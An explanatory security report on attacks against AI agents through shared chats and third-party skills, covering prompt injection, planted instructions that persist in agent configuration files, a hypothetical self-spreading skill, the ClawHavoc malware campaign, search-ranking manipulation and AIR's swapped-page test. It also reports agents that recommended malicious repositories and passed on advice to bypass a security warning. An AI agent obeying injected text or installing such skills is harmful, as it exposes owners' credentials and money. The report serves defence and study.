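# Security threats when AI agents share channels and install third-party skills

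## How agents read messages and load skills

An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads text and produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command, edit a file or send a message. A program around the model carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The agent's owner is the person who set it up and whose instructions it should follow. Since late 2025 many owners have connected their agents to group chats and forums, where other people and other agents write to them. They have also installed skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that anyone can publish. Messages and skills, both of which attackers used in 2026, let strangers put text in front of the model, and skills also let them supply code.

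Several of the cases involve OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the owner's computer or a server, sends text to a model such as Claude or GPT, and takes requests through messaging apps like Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord. Owners find and install skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. Anyone with an old enough account on the code-sharing site GitHub can upload skills there. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each listing shows the publisher (the account that uploaded the skill), the versions and files, the download count and the result of a security scan.

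### From a group chat to a tool call

Suppose Ana has added her OpenClaw agent to a hiking club's group chat. Cole, a member she has never met, posts a message about the next trip. According to *Groups*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the program drops the message if Ana has not approved the group. If she has, the program checks whether the message mentions the agent. Cole's message doesn't, so the program stores the text and does nothing more.

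An hour later Ana mentions the agent and asks it to put the trip in her calendar. She is on the list of approved senders, so her message starts a run. By default, that list controls only who can start a run. Unless the owner turns on a filter, the model also receives stored messages from every sender, so it gets Cole's text along with Ana's request.

Both enter the context window, the text that a model processes at one time. OpenClaw's *Context* lists the window's other contents. The system prompt comes first and contains the standing instructions that OpenClaw assembles for each run: rules, a list of tools, a list of skills and several files from the agent's folder. The conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls and any attachments follow. In a sample printout on that page, the system prompt alone is 38,412 characters long, while Ana's request is a single line.

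OpenClaw puts a sender label in front of each group message and wraps chat history, quoted replies and forwarded text in blocks labelled untrusted, as OpenClaw's *Messages* describes. But these labels are text in the same window as the messages. Model providers also divide the window into roles, such as "system" and "user", and train their models to give the system's text more weight. These roles don't separate Ana from Cole, because OpenClaw gives the untrusted blocks the user role, the same role as Ana's own request. The model has to infer from the labels whose instructions to follow, and the labels don't prevent it from getting this wrong.

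Programmers solved a similar problem in databases with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's typed values separately, so the database can never run a value as a command. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that skills have no such separation. Their argument about skill files applies equally well to chat messages.

Prompt injection exploits this gap. An attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. Cole's message might contain a sentence telling any agent that reads it to send him the owner's calendar. If the model complied, its next output would be a tool call, and the program would carry it out just as if Ana had asked. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that web pages, emails and attachments can also carry instructions, even when only the owner can message the agent.

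The same page cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have stronger successors. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions alone was at least as high and probably higher. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenClaw also reports published success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to a particular defence.

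The effects of a successful injection depend on the agent's tools. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an OpenClaw agent shares its authority to use those tools, and by default commands run on the owner's machine without a request for approval. The owner has to switch on the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, secrets and networks the agent can reach. The developers describe most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They do not count prompt injection alone as a flaw in OpenClaw, and they close such reports without action unless the attack also gets past an access rule, a login or a sandbox. This policy is defensible because OpenClaw's developers cannot repair other companies' models, but it leaves the owner responsible for limiting the damage.

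### From a marketplace to a running script

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard on December 18. It has since handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. Li and colleagues count several dozen products that have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. OpenClaw also follows it. In *Agent Skills* (2025), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified."

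Owners have good reason to install skills. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which carefully prepared skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average. Skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points.

Take an invented and harmless skill called trip-costs, which splits the cost of a group trip. It is a folder with three files: SKILL.md, a note on exchange rates called currencies.md, and a short program called split.py. Only SKILL.md is compulsory. It might look like this:

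```
---
name: trip-costs
description: Works out who owes whom after a group trip.
  Use when the user asks to split shared costs.
---
Read the receipts in the folder that the user names.
If they are in more than one currency, follow currencies.md.
Then run split.py and show the result as a table.
```

When Ana installs trip-costs from ClawHub, OpenClaw copies the skill's folder into her agent's workspace, the directory where the agent keeps its files. From the next session on, the agent loads the skill in stages. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* calls this design progressive disclosure.

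At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt. These use few tokens, so an owner can keep dozens of skills installed. When Ana asks her agent to split the costs of the hiking trip, the model compares her request with the descriptions, finds a match, and uses a tool to read the body of that skill's SKILL.md into the context window. The model itself chooses the skill, based on a description that the publisher wrote.

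The model uses the remaining files only when it needs them. If some receipts are in euros and others in Swiss francs, it reads currencies.md. It can run split.py without reading the code, so only the output, a table of debts, enters the context window. This saves space, but if split.py also copied Ana's passwords, the table would look the same and nothing in the context window would suggest a problem.

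The script has the same privileges as the account running the agent, which on a personal computer is normally the owner's. It can therefore read Ana's documents, use her saved logins and open network connections. Some products limit this access. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's online service but with full local privileges under Claude Code, the company's coding agent, though Claude Code now offers isolation as an option. The format also has an optional field where an author can list the tools a skill may use, but the specification does not require anyone to enforce it. Claude Code applies the field, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

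Li and colleagues define *A* as the set of all actions open to the agent and *D* as the set of actions that a skill declares. For trip-costs, *D* contains only reading some receipts, running a calculation and showing a table. Ana approves the skill on the basis of *D*, but unless her software adds limits of its own, the skill can direct the agent to do anything in *A*, including actions outside *D* that an attacker could exploit.

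They also argue that an active skill has the same standing as the system prompt, so the agent follows its instructions without asking the user to confirm each action. This is only partly literal for OpenClaw, which puts a skill's name and description in the system prompt but has the agent read the body of SKILL.md from a file. In practice, the agent still treats the body as instructions to follow. Ana installed the skill for that purpose, and an agent that was suspicious of every skill would get no use out of any of them. Models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and the owner's request.

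### Files that outlast the conversation

A context window is temporary, so an agent needs text on disk to carry anything from one session to the next. OpenClaw keeps two kinds of text file. Configuration files steer the agent's behaviour. AGENTS.md holds its operating instructions and SOUL.md holds its persona and limits, and OpenClaw loads both at the start of every session. Memory files record what has happened, with a log for each day and MEMORY.md for facts worth keeping. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends loading MEMORY.md only in the owner's private session and never in group chats. An agent with normal file access can edit all of these files.

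How long a sentence influences the agent depends on where it is stored. Cole's sentence in the hiking chat stops influencing the agent once that conversation drops out of the context window. If the agent copies the sentence into AGENTS.md, it returns in the system prompt at the start of every session, without Cole's name unless the agent noted the source. The model then has even less information about where the sentence came from than it had in the chat, where a label at least named the sender.

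A skill can make the same kind of edit. Li and colleagues observe that a skill that rewrites one of these files changes what the agent does in sessions where the skill is never active. Removing the skill's folder would not undo the change. Keeping MEMORY.md out of group chats protects the owner's private details, but anything planted in the file still reaches the model in private sessions. In one set-up that OpenClaw documents, private sessions have full access to the machine, while group chats run in a sandbox.

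### How skills differ from ordinary software packages

Programmers have for decades installed code written by strangers from public collections such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and third-party skills carry much of the same risk. Anyone can publish, a publisher can choose a name that resembles a popular one, an attacker can take over a trusted publisher's account, and the code usually runs with the privileges of whoever installed it. The standard advice also applies to skills. OpenClaw tells owners to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before use, and Anthropic recommends installing only from trusted sources and auditing anything else.

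A skill's instruction file is new because the agent acts on its plain-language text, whereas a computer running a software package does not act on the package's manual. Even a skill with no script can therefore contain instructions for the agent to use its own tools to read a file, send it somewhere or delete it.

Instructions written in prose are harder to inspect than code. A reviewer can, with effort, trace what code does, and has tools developed over decades to help. The effect of a sentence depends on the model that reads it, the rest of the context window and what the owner has asked for. "Send the receipts to the treasurer" is sensible in a club's accounting skill, but the same words in another skill could be theft. Li and colleagues concede that even a defender who reads every file cannot foresee all the behaviour the text will produce across all possible requests.

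ChatGPT plugins, an earlier design that OpenAI introduced in 2023, avoided much of this. They ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations listed in a formal declaration, and went through a review before publication. But they were hard to write and could not describe a procedure with many steps. Few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Skills caught on partly because anyone who can write instructions can make one, which also makes them hard to police. According to Li and colleagues, the major marketplaces require no security review before publication. OpenClaw, however, runs automated checks on skills published on ClawHub and can hold or block a release.

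### The message route and the skill route

An attacker who uses messages needs only a shared channel, which is any place where an agent reads text from parties other than its owner. Examples include group chats and Moltbook, a social network for agents. Nobody has to install anything, but the messages are labeled as coming from a stranger, the attacker has to persuade the model to follow them, and they don't outlast the conversation unless they are saved to a file.

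A malicious skill, one published or altered to harm the people who install it, is harder to deliver than a message because someone must choose to install it. That is why the attackers behind the ClawHavoc campaign uploaded nearly 1,200 of them. Once installed, a malicious skill has few of the message's weaknesses. The agent receives its text as instructions that the owner seems to have requested and loads its description in every session, and the skill can include code that the model never reads.

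A message that recommends a skill combines the two routes. Cole could write in the hiking chat that another cost-splitting skill handles foreign currencies better. Installing a skill from ClawHub takes a single command, and an agent that can run commands without approval can do that by itself. The new skill could add a line to AGENTS.md telling the agent to recommend it elsewhere, and every agent that installed it would do the same. This would be a worm, an attack in which each infected agent infects others with no further work by the attacker. It could also spread outside group chats, because agents that share one OpenClaw installation can message each other by default, according to OpenClaw's documentation. In a WhatsApp group, OpenClaw has no separate account and writes from its owner's, so the next group would see the recommendation coming from Ana.

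## The ClawHavoc campaign on the ClawHub marketplace

The first large attack through third-party skills began in the last week of January 2026, while OpenClaw was quickly gaining users and going through two name changes. To publish on ClawHub, uploaders needed only a GitHub account at least one week old. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by the emergency response team of the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, names no other restriction. An attacker could meet this requirement by registering accounts and waiting a week.

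Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. It posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Antiy's timeline names three more over the next two days, but the group OpenSourceMalware counted at least 14 uploads between 27 and 29 January, all posing as tools for cryptocurrency trading or wallets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

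Koi Security, a company that checks software from public marketplaces, disclosed the attack the next day. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had been using an OpenClaw agent for security work, and he used it to help review all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. He confirmed that 341 were malicious. Of these, 335 used nearly identical tactics, and Koi named that group ClawHavoc.

### A plausible tool with a prerequisite

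Suppose Ana, the owner from the hiking club, looks on ClawHub for a skill that summarises YouTube videos. She finds one with long, professional documentation. Antiy found instruction files of 500 to 700 lines and suspects that the attackers used AI to write them. A note under the heading "Prerequisites" directs her to an outside page to download a helper program, which the skill supposedly needs but which is actually the malware.

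On a Mac, the download was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals can buy on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions, documents and the keys that programmers use to log in to servers, and it looks for more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Antiy found that it also opens a fake dialog box asking for the computer's password. Windows users got a different program that recorded their keystrokes.

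Antiy classes this as a form of ClickFix, a trick that spread from 2024 in which attackers use a page to persuade people to run a harmful command, supposedly to fix a problem. It works well on technically skilled people, who are used to installing extra components to get a new tool running. The trick also kept the malware out of the skill. Most ClawHavoc folders held only text and a link, and the text resembled the set-up notes of legitimate skills, many of which do need a helper program.

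The accounts differ on who was meant to follow the instructions. Koi mostly describes a user following them, while *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes them as directions to the agent. Either could happen, since people and agents read the same SKILL.md. Nobody has published figures on how often each did. The difference matters for defence because a sandbox around the agent would not protect Ana if she ran the installer herself in an ordinary terminal.

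The other six malicious skills Koi found worked differently. Three required a fake login tool. Two were Polymarket tools that appeared to work but contained a hidden line of code that gave the attacker control of the computer when someone used the search function. The last, disguised as a weather assistant, sent the attacker a file in which OpenClaw kept access keys for paid AI services. The harmful code in the Polymarket and weather skills was in the skills themselves, so a careful reader of the scripts could have found it, though in the Polymarket tools it sat among hundreds of lines of working code.

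### The names the attackers chose

The attackers published the same few skills many times. Koi's list includes about two dozen skills called "wallet-tracker" followed by five random characters, and similar sets for YouTube summaries, stock prices and trends on X. Someone searching for one of these tools would have found many malicious copies.

Cryptocurrency tools made up the largest category, with 111 skills. Koi also counted 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools, 34 Polymarket bots, 28 programs that promised to update other software and 17 that claimed to connect to Google's office applications. Another 29 used misspellings of ClawHub's name, such as "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped it. Koi's categories add up to 345, ten more than its total for the campaign, so these figures are approximate.

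The skills' names suggest that the attackers wanted to steal cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover once stolen. People who install wallet trackers are likely to own some. An updater has an obvious reason to download and run other programs, so its prerequisites look less odd.

### How many malicious skills there were

Several companies counted malicious skills in February, with very different results. The security company Snyk confirmed 76, the blockchain security company SlowMist counted 472, and Antiy counted 1,184.

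| Source | Date (2026) | Malicious skills | Total examined | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | Every skill on ClawHub at the time of the audit; 335 belong to ClawHavoc |
| SlowMist | February | 472 | None quoted with the figure | Skills that SlowMist judged malicious |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | No matching total | Packages in ClawHub's upload history, including deleted ones |
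| Snyk | February | 76 | 3,984 | Harmful instructions that human reviewers confirmed |
| Koi Security, update | 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 | Koi's findings to date as the marketplace grew |

Koi examined the marketplace as it stood around the end of January. Antiy reviewed the upload history four days later and included everything ClawHub had already removed. Antiy also uses the name ClawHavoc more broadly, to include the weather assistant and the Polymarket tools that Koi treated as separate from the campaign. Uploads probably continued after Koi's disclosure, since Antiy's timeline accounts for only about 390 malicious skills up to 31 January.

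Dividing Antiy's 1,184 malicious packages by Koi's total of 2,857 skills, which gives 41%, does not measure how much of ClawHub was malicious. Antiy's count includes deleted packages and, most likely, packages uploaded after Koi's earlier snapshot. Antiy's own total of 3,498 is no better as a denominator, because it counts the skills that remained after the clean-up and so leaves out most of the malicious ones.

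Percentages are more reliable when the number of malicious skills and the total come from the same scan. Koi's first audit found that 12% of skills were malicious. Unit 42 cites a figure of about 17% from the antivirus company Bitdefender, among the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. Snyk confirmed 1.9% of the 3,984 skills it scanned as malicious and rated at least one problem as critical in 534 of them, or 13.4%. Not all of those 534 are attacks, because a critical problem can be a careless mistake in a legitimate skill. Koi's update works out at 7.7%, but the malicious share of skills still on offer was probably lower, since its count of 824 malicious skills appears to be a running total that includes skills ClawHub had taken down.

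The package counts are an even poorer guide to the number of attackers. Twelve accounts uploaded all 1,184 packages that Antiy counted, and two of those accounts uploaded 1,067 of them, or 90%. Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub’s AI Plugin Ecosystem* covers an analysis by SlowMist, which found hundreds of skills relying on the same few domains and internet addresses. Suspending the two largest publishers early would have removed most of the problem. A daily upload limit for new accounts would have slowed the campaign considerably, though the attackers could have registered more accounts.

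### How many computers were infected

Neither Koi nor Antiy reports how many machines were infected. When Antiy published its report, 60 malicious packages from one account were still online, with 14,285 downloads in total, or about 240 each. Those downloads don't measure the number of victims, because the counter also goes up when a researcher or an automated scanner fetches a copy, and one person can download a skill several times. Most ClawHavoc skills also did no damage until a person or an agent installed the supposed prerequisite.

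In the same month, password-stealing malware took OpenClaw's configuration files, cryptographic keys and stored personal context from a user's live system, according to a report by the company Hudson Rock. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 26-03* (2026), a monthly digest by the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, relays the report. CERT-EU does not connect the infection to a ClawHub skill, but the case shows that a thief can take passwords from such a machine, along with the files that describe the owner and let the agent log in to other services.

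The public evidence supports a claim about how many malicious skills attackers published, but not an estimate of how many people they robbed. The true number of victims could be large, since Atomic Stealer works quietly, many victims would have no reason to suspect a skill, and people who lose cryptocurrency do not always report it.

### A report button, then automatic scanning

ClawHub first relied on user reports. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's founder, added a button that let any logged-in user report a skill. Each user could have up to 20 reports open at a time. According to Antiy, the site automatically hid a skill once three different users had reported it. Meanwhile, volunteers and staff removed malicious skills by hand.

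Antiy judged these measures necessary but far from sufficient, and pointed to the mix of automated analysis, spot checks and pre-listing review that phone app stores have developed over years. Reports can only come from people who notice something wrong. A careful reader might question an odd prerequisite, but someone whose passwords were stolen without their noticing has nothing to report until later. At three reports each, hiding all 386 skills uploaded in a single day required more than a thousand reports.

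Automatic scanning arrived within a week. VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, announced on 2 February that its Code Insight tool could now analyse OpenClaw skills. The tool uses a language model, at that time Gemini 3 Flash, to read SKILL.md and then the skill's other files, including scripts, and summarise what the skill does. It looks for downloads of outside code, access to sensitive data, network connections and text that might push an agent into unsafe behaviour. Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* dates VirusTotal's partnership with ClawHub to 7 February.

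According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each skill's files into one archive and computes a fingerprint, a short string that changes if any file changes. If VirusTotal has already analysed an archive with that fingerprint, ClawHub uses the existing result. Otherwise it uploads the archive for a new analysis. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated "benign", adds a warning to "suspicious" ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of "malicious" ones. VirusTotal rescans every active skill daily in case its assessment has changed.

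In this first version, the scan ran after publication, so people could install a skill before it had a verdict. OpenClaw also acknowledged a larger gap, calling the scanning "not a silver bullet" and warning that a skill that tells an agent in ordinary language to do harm would match no virus signature. Code Insight's language model covers part of that gap because it analyzes the prose as well as the code, but it must classify an instruction as honest or deceptive from the text alone.

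ClawHub later added its own check, ClawScan, which also uses a language model. It compares what a skill claims to do with its files and with the requirements its publisher has declared. On one audit page from April, ClawHub flagged a publishing and social media posting skill because it depended on a command-line tool that its listing did not mention. ClawHub advised owners to give the skill only access keys with limited permissions, and to treat it as untrusted if they could not verify the tool or the publisher. Such a mismatch is a useful warning sign, though it can result from carelessness as well as dishonesty.

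### What Unit 42 found in the spring

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, while both scanners were running, and found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked. It reported all five, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them.

Two of the skills Unit 42 found closely resembled those in ClawHavoc. They offered help with TradingView, a site for financial charts, but required Mac users to first complete a set-up step on an outside page, which installed a password stealer. The attackers had a new server and new malware, but used the same trick that Koi had described in more than 300 skills three months earlier. One of the two skills had passed ClawHub's automated audit and the other had no verdict. This is Unit 42's most damaging finding, because a scanner built in response to ClawHavoc should recognise the method used in that campaign.

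The third skill delivered Atomic Stealer from the same server as the original campaign, which was still active. Its publisher had built it to exploit a technical limit of automated scanners, and VirusTotal rated it clean. The security company JFrog had already exposed the skill in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub needed someone to act on published research, as well as a better scanner.

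The remaining two contained no malware. Money-radar offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time an agent used the skill, it fetched a list of about 60 financial products, each with a referral link, from the publisher's server. The skill's instructions required the agent to always use those links. The publisher earned commission and could change the list at any time without updating the skill. An owner who asked for the best savings account would get advice that looked neutral but was based on the publisher's list.

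The other skill, letssendit, had agents pool money in the operator's wallet to buy a new cryptocurrency token. The operator would buy the token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, then launch it publicly. Outside buyers could then mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme, in which insiders inflate a price and sell to latecomers. The scheme could harm the owners whose agents paid in, as well as outside buyers who had never installed a skill. Unit 42 gives no figure for the money raised or lost.

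These two cases are hard for a scanner to detect because the harmful act is close to the advertised one. Many legitimate skills fetch data from a server, many websites earn referral fees, and a trading skill is supposed to spend money. It is debatable whether money-radar was malicious or just dishonest marketing. Its instructions mentioned the tracking in the links, but it was mainly the agent that read them, and the owner saw only the recommendation. Letssendit is a clearer case because the operator took the best price at the expense of the agents that had supplied the money. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports a similar shift. Its April scan of ClawHub found known malware samples alongside newer attacks that work through a skill's own functions.

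Unit 42 reported five skills in four months but does not state how many it examined, so the number gives no failure rate for scanning and does not show that the problem was nearly solved. Tencent's scan covered more than 50,000 skills, about 17 times as many as Koi's first audit. Unit 42's employer sells protection against such attacks, including Koi's product, so broader claims about the danger should be treated with care. This commercial interest does not cast doubt on the five cases, which Unit 42 documented in detail and OpenClaw acted on.

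### ClawHub's rules since June 2026

On 1 June ClawHub announced a third layer of checks with the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose tool SkillSpector looks for patterns such as hidden instructions, attempts to override the owner's instructions and the sending of data to outside addresses. The results can help even with an honest skill. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Guide*, an audit page for a set of skills for the site's own maintainers, reports nothing hidden but warns that some of the commands could affect real users and published content.

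Publishing is still open to the public, but abuse now has more consequences. OpenClaw's rules in force in June 2026 let ClawHub combine automated checks, statistical signs of abuse, user reports and staff review. Staff can hide or delete a listing, block downloads of an unsafe release, cancel a publisher's access keys and ban repeat or severe offenders. They do not have to warn the publisher first in obvious cases. Users can now report a skill for suspicious installation instructions or impersonation, the two main features of ClawHavoc.

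ClawHub can also place a publisher under a moderation hold, which hides the account's future uploads until someone has reviewed the problem. A hold would have been useful on 31 January, when a single account published 354 malicious skills, but it does less against an attacker who opens a new account for each upload. ClawHub does not maintain third-party skills or fix their security flaws, so an owner who finds a bug in a legitimate skill has to raise it with the publisher.

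### DeepSeek-Claw, a skill from outside the marketplace

ClawHub's rules apply only to ClawHub, but owners can install skills from anywhere. In March 2026, the security company Zscaler found a skill called DeepSeek-Claw, advertised as a way to connect OpenClaw to the models of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 26-06* (2026), the skill tricked developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps. CERT-EU lists compromised developer computers among the effects, along with possible access to connected services and code repositories.

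CERT-EU's entry summarises Zscaler's research, so it is not independent confirmation. The original account, *Malicious OpenClaw Skill Distributes Remcos RAT and GhostLoader* (Wani, 2026), locates the skill in a GitHub repository and does not mention ClawHub. It also lists 13 similar repositories, several named after other AI products or trading sites.

The attack again relied on installation instructions, which this time offered two routes. On Windows, an automatic route installed Remcos, which gives an attacker remote control of the computer, records keystrokes and steals the browser data that keeps a user logged in. The manual route, which also worked on Macs and Linux machines, installed GhostLoader, which collects passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys from programmers' machines. The Windows installer ran without showing the user anything, and Wani argues that an agent working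 through the set-up could start it with no human involved. Wani shows that the instructions allowed this, but does not count victims or report any observed case of an agent doing it unprompted.

ClawHub's scanners, report button and bans did not protect owners who found DeepSeek-Claw on GitHub. Wani recommends that organisations keep a list of approved skills and block all others, wherever they come from. Such a list would also have kept out most of ClawHavoc, but someone has to examine each skill before adding it, which can take a lot of reading, as the two Polymarket tools with hidden code show.

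## How malicious skills win searches, approval and installs

Anyone drawing up a list of approved skills still has to find candidates among far too many to look through. In November 2026, ClawHub hosted more than 85,000 skills and the index SkillsMP listed over 4 million SKILL.md files, according to *Skill-Composer* (2026), which presents a tool for choosing among them. People and agents consider the few skills that a search returns, so an attacker gains a lot by getting a malicious one into those results. Someone must then choose and install it, and on some sites a reviewer must approve it first.

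### Moving a skill up the search results

Many marketplaces search by meaning as well as by matching words. An embedding model converts each skill's text and the search query into lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The marketplace then ranks skills by how close their lists are to the query's. Publishers write the text for their skills, so they can influence their ranking.

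Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, measured how much edits to SKILL.md alone can help a skill in search. They took 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories such as email, travel and tax. For each skill, a program searched for a short addition to SKILL.md that would bring the text closer to a query like "travel". The additions were about 20 tokens long, roughly 1% of an average file, and did not change how the skills worked. In one published example, the program added a string of loosely related words to the end of a travel-planning skill's file.

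Their best-known result is a pairwise win rate of 86.14%, meaning that in 86% of pairs, the altered copy of a skill scored higher than its own original for the target query. The average gain in score was 16.4%. The win rate does not measure how often altered skills beat competing skills or came first in searches, and it applies to a single embedding model from OpenAI. It cannot come from exactly 100 pairs but fits 87 wins out of 101, so the count probably included one extra file, which makes no practical difference.

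Rank matters more to an attacker than score. Against the top 20 skills in the same category, the altered skills reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. Before the edits, those shares were about 50% and 15%, because ten of any 20 skills are in the top ten and three are in the top three. The edits therefore nearly quadrupled the top-three share.

An attacker does much better by testing directly against the embedding model that the marketplace uses than by tuning on other models, and anyone can pay for access to OpenAI's. Saha and colleagues tuned some additions on two freely available embedding models and then tried them on OpenAI's. The scores still rose for about 80% of skills, but with the simpler tuning method only about half of the skills reached the top ten, no more than chance would give. A more complex method, which used the free models' internal workings, got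 60% to 62% into the top ten.

Popularity also affects a skill's ranking on ClawHub. Saha and colleagues approximated that ranking with a score that adds a word match, a meaning match and a bonus of 0.08 × log(1 + downloads). They gave the altered skills 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, and the altered versions beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. Because the bonus is logarithmic, early downloads raise the score far more than later ones. If the logarithm is natural, the first 579 downloads add 0.51 and the next 5,200 add only 0.18, so a publisher who fakes downloads gets most of the benefit from the first few hundred.

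In a test based on ClawHub's 50 newest skills, altered versions won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because competing skills had gained downloads by then. The popularity bonus therefore holds back new skills, which start with no downloads, at least when they don't fake their numbers. All of these tests used the researchers' own imitation of the ranking, so results on ClawHub's live search could differ.

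### Getting an agent to choose the skill

Suppose Ana asks her agent to find a skill for planning trips. The agent gets a handful of results and compares their descriptions, which the skills' publishers wrote. To test how much wording affects the agent's choice, Saha and colleagues offered an agent two versions of the same skill, one with its original description and one with a sentence added. The added sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, pressed the agent to use it, or claimed that it was recently maintained or trustworthy.

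GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B each made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills, four kinds of extra sentence and five user requests per skill. On average, they picked the version with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gemma and Qwen each exceeded 80%, so the two OpenAI models averaged about 75% at most. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may choose differently.

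Exaggeration and pressure worked best. Some of the effect is sensible behaviour, since a careful person choosing between two identical skills would probably also take the one advertised as actively maintained. But a publisher can easily make that claim even if it is false, and the agent has only the publisher's word for it.

The experiment also required a choice between nearly identical skills, while a real search returns skills that differ in what they do. The 77.6% figure therefore measures how much wording affects the choice when the skills are otherwise similar. An attacker can create that situation by copying a popular skill.

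A skill's description still matters after installation, because the agent also uses it to decide which installed skill should handle a request. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) compares this to phone apps competing for user traffic. An exaggerated description can take requests away from rival skills, so even honest publishers have a reason to exaggerate, which makes exaggeration a poor sign of malice.

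Agents have already recommended real malware in this way. In July 2026 the security company Island reported on FakeGit, a campaign of roughly 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or as MCP servers (programs that give agents extra tools). According to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026), Island's researchers asked agents to find tools without giving them links, and Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious repository as their first choice for a free Walmart tool.

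Claude Code did somewhat better when the researchers asked it for a free "cinematic prompt" skill. It recommended a legitimate skill, but in the same run it also passed on the malicious skill's installation steps, including advice to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, it inspected the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it. These individual examples don't establish how often the agent fails.

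### AIR's test with a page that changed

In June 2026 the security company AIR reported a test of the remaining steps: getting other people's approval, passing a scan and being installed by strangers. Its skill, brand-landingpage, interviewed users about their brand and built them a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR says the preparation took less than an hour.

AIR first submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that already held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. Stars belong to a whole repository, so the new skill shared the stars people had given for earlier work. AIR then bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

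The skill's set-up step sent the agent to documentation for Stitch at a web address AIR owned. During the review, that address led to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, based on the email addresses it received. An agent counted as reached if it read the changed page, followed it and ran the script. That is much more than seeing the advertisement or installing the skill, but less than "hijacked", the word in AIR's title, might suggest. AIR also says it could have taken full control of every agent, but that would have required a different script. Full control is plausible for an agent with its owner's full privileges, though a sandbox or an approval prompt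 would have stopped some of the agents.

Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the count of 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) attributes that figure, the presence of corporate accounts and the claim of full control to the company, and notes that AIR was about to launch a marketplace of managed skills. Repeated runs by one user or visits from other researchers' test machines could have raised the number. Li and colleagues list the 26,000 among documented incidents without this caution, and so does *Partnering with Air*, published by AIR's investor Sequoia Capital. Both rely on AIR's report, so neither is independent evidence.

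The method has better support. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked AIR's story against the public record on GitHub, including the submission, the review and the skill file, which was still available three months later. Hoppe found no malicious line in the file. It instructed the agent to consult the latest documentation, install anything missing and spare the user the technical details, which is ordinary advice for new software. The only thing wrong was the documentation address, which contained the product's name but did not belong to Google. A reviewer who did not know the real address had little chance of noticing.

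The Hacker News also confirms that the scanners AIR named, from Cisco, NVIDIA and the marketplace skills.sh, examine only the files a publisher submits, and notes that others had independently demonstrated the same limitation. This weakness exists regardless of how many agents AIR reached.

### Copied skills that turned malicious

A month later, a real thief used a similar delay. The campaign ran on skills.sh, a public directory that the web-hosting company Vercel operates for skills stored in GitHub repositories. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign day by day.

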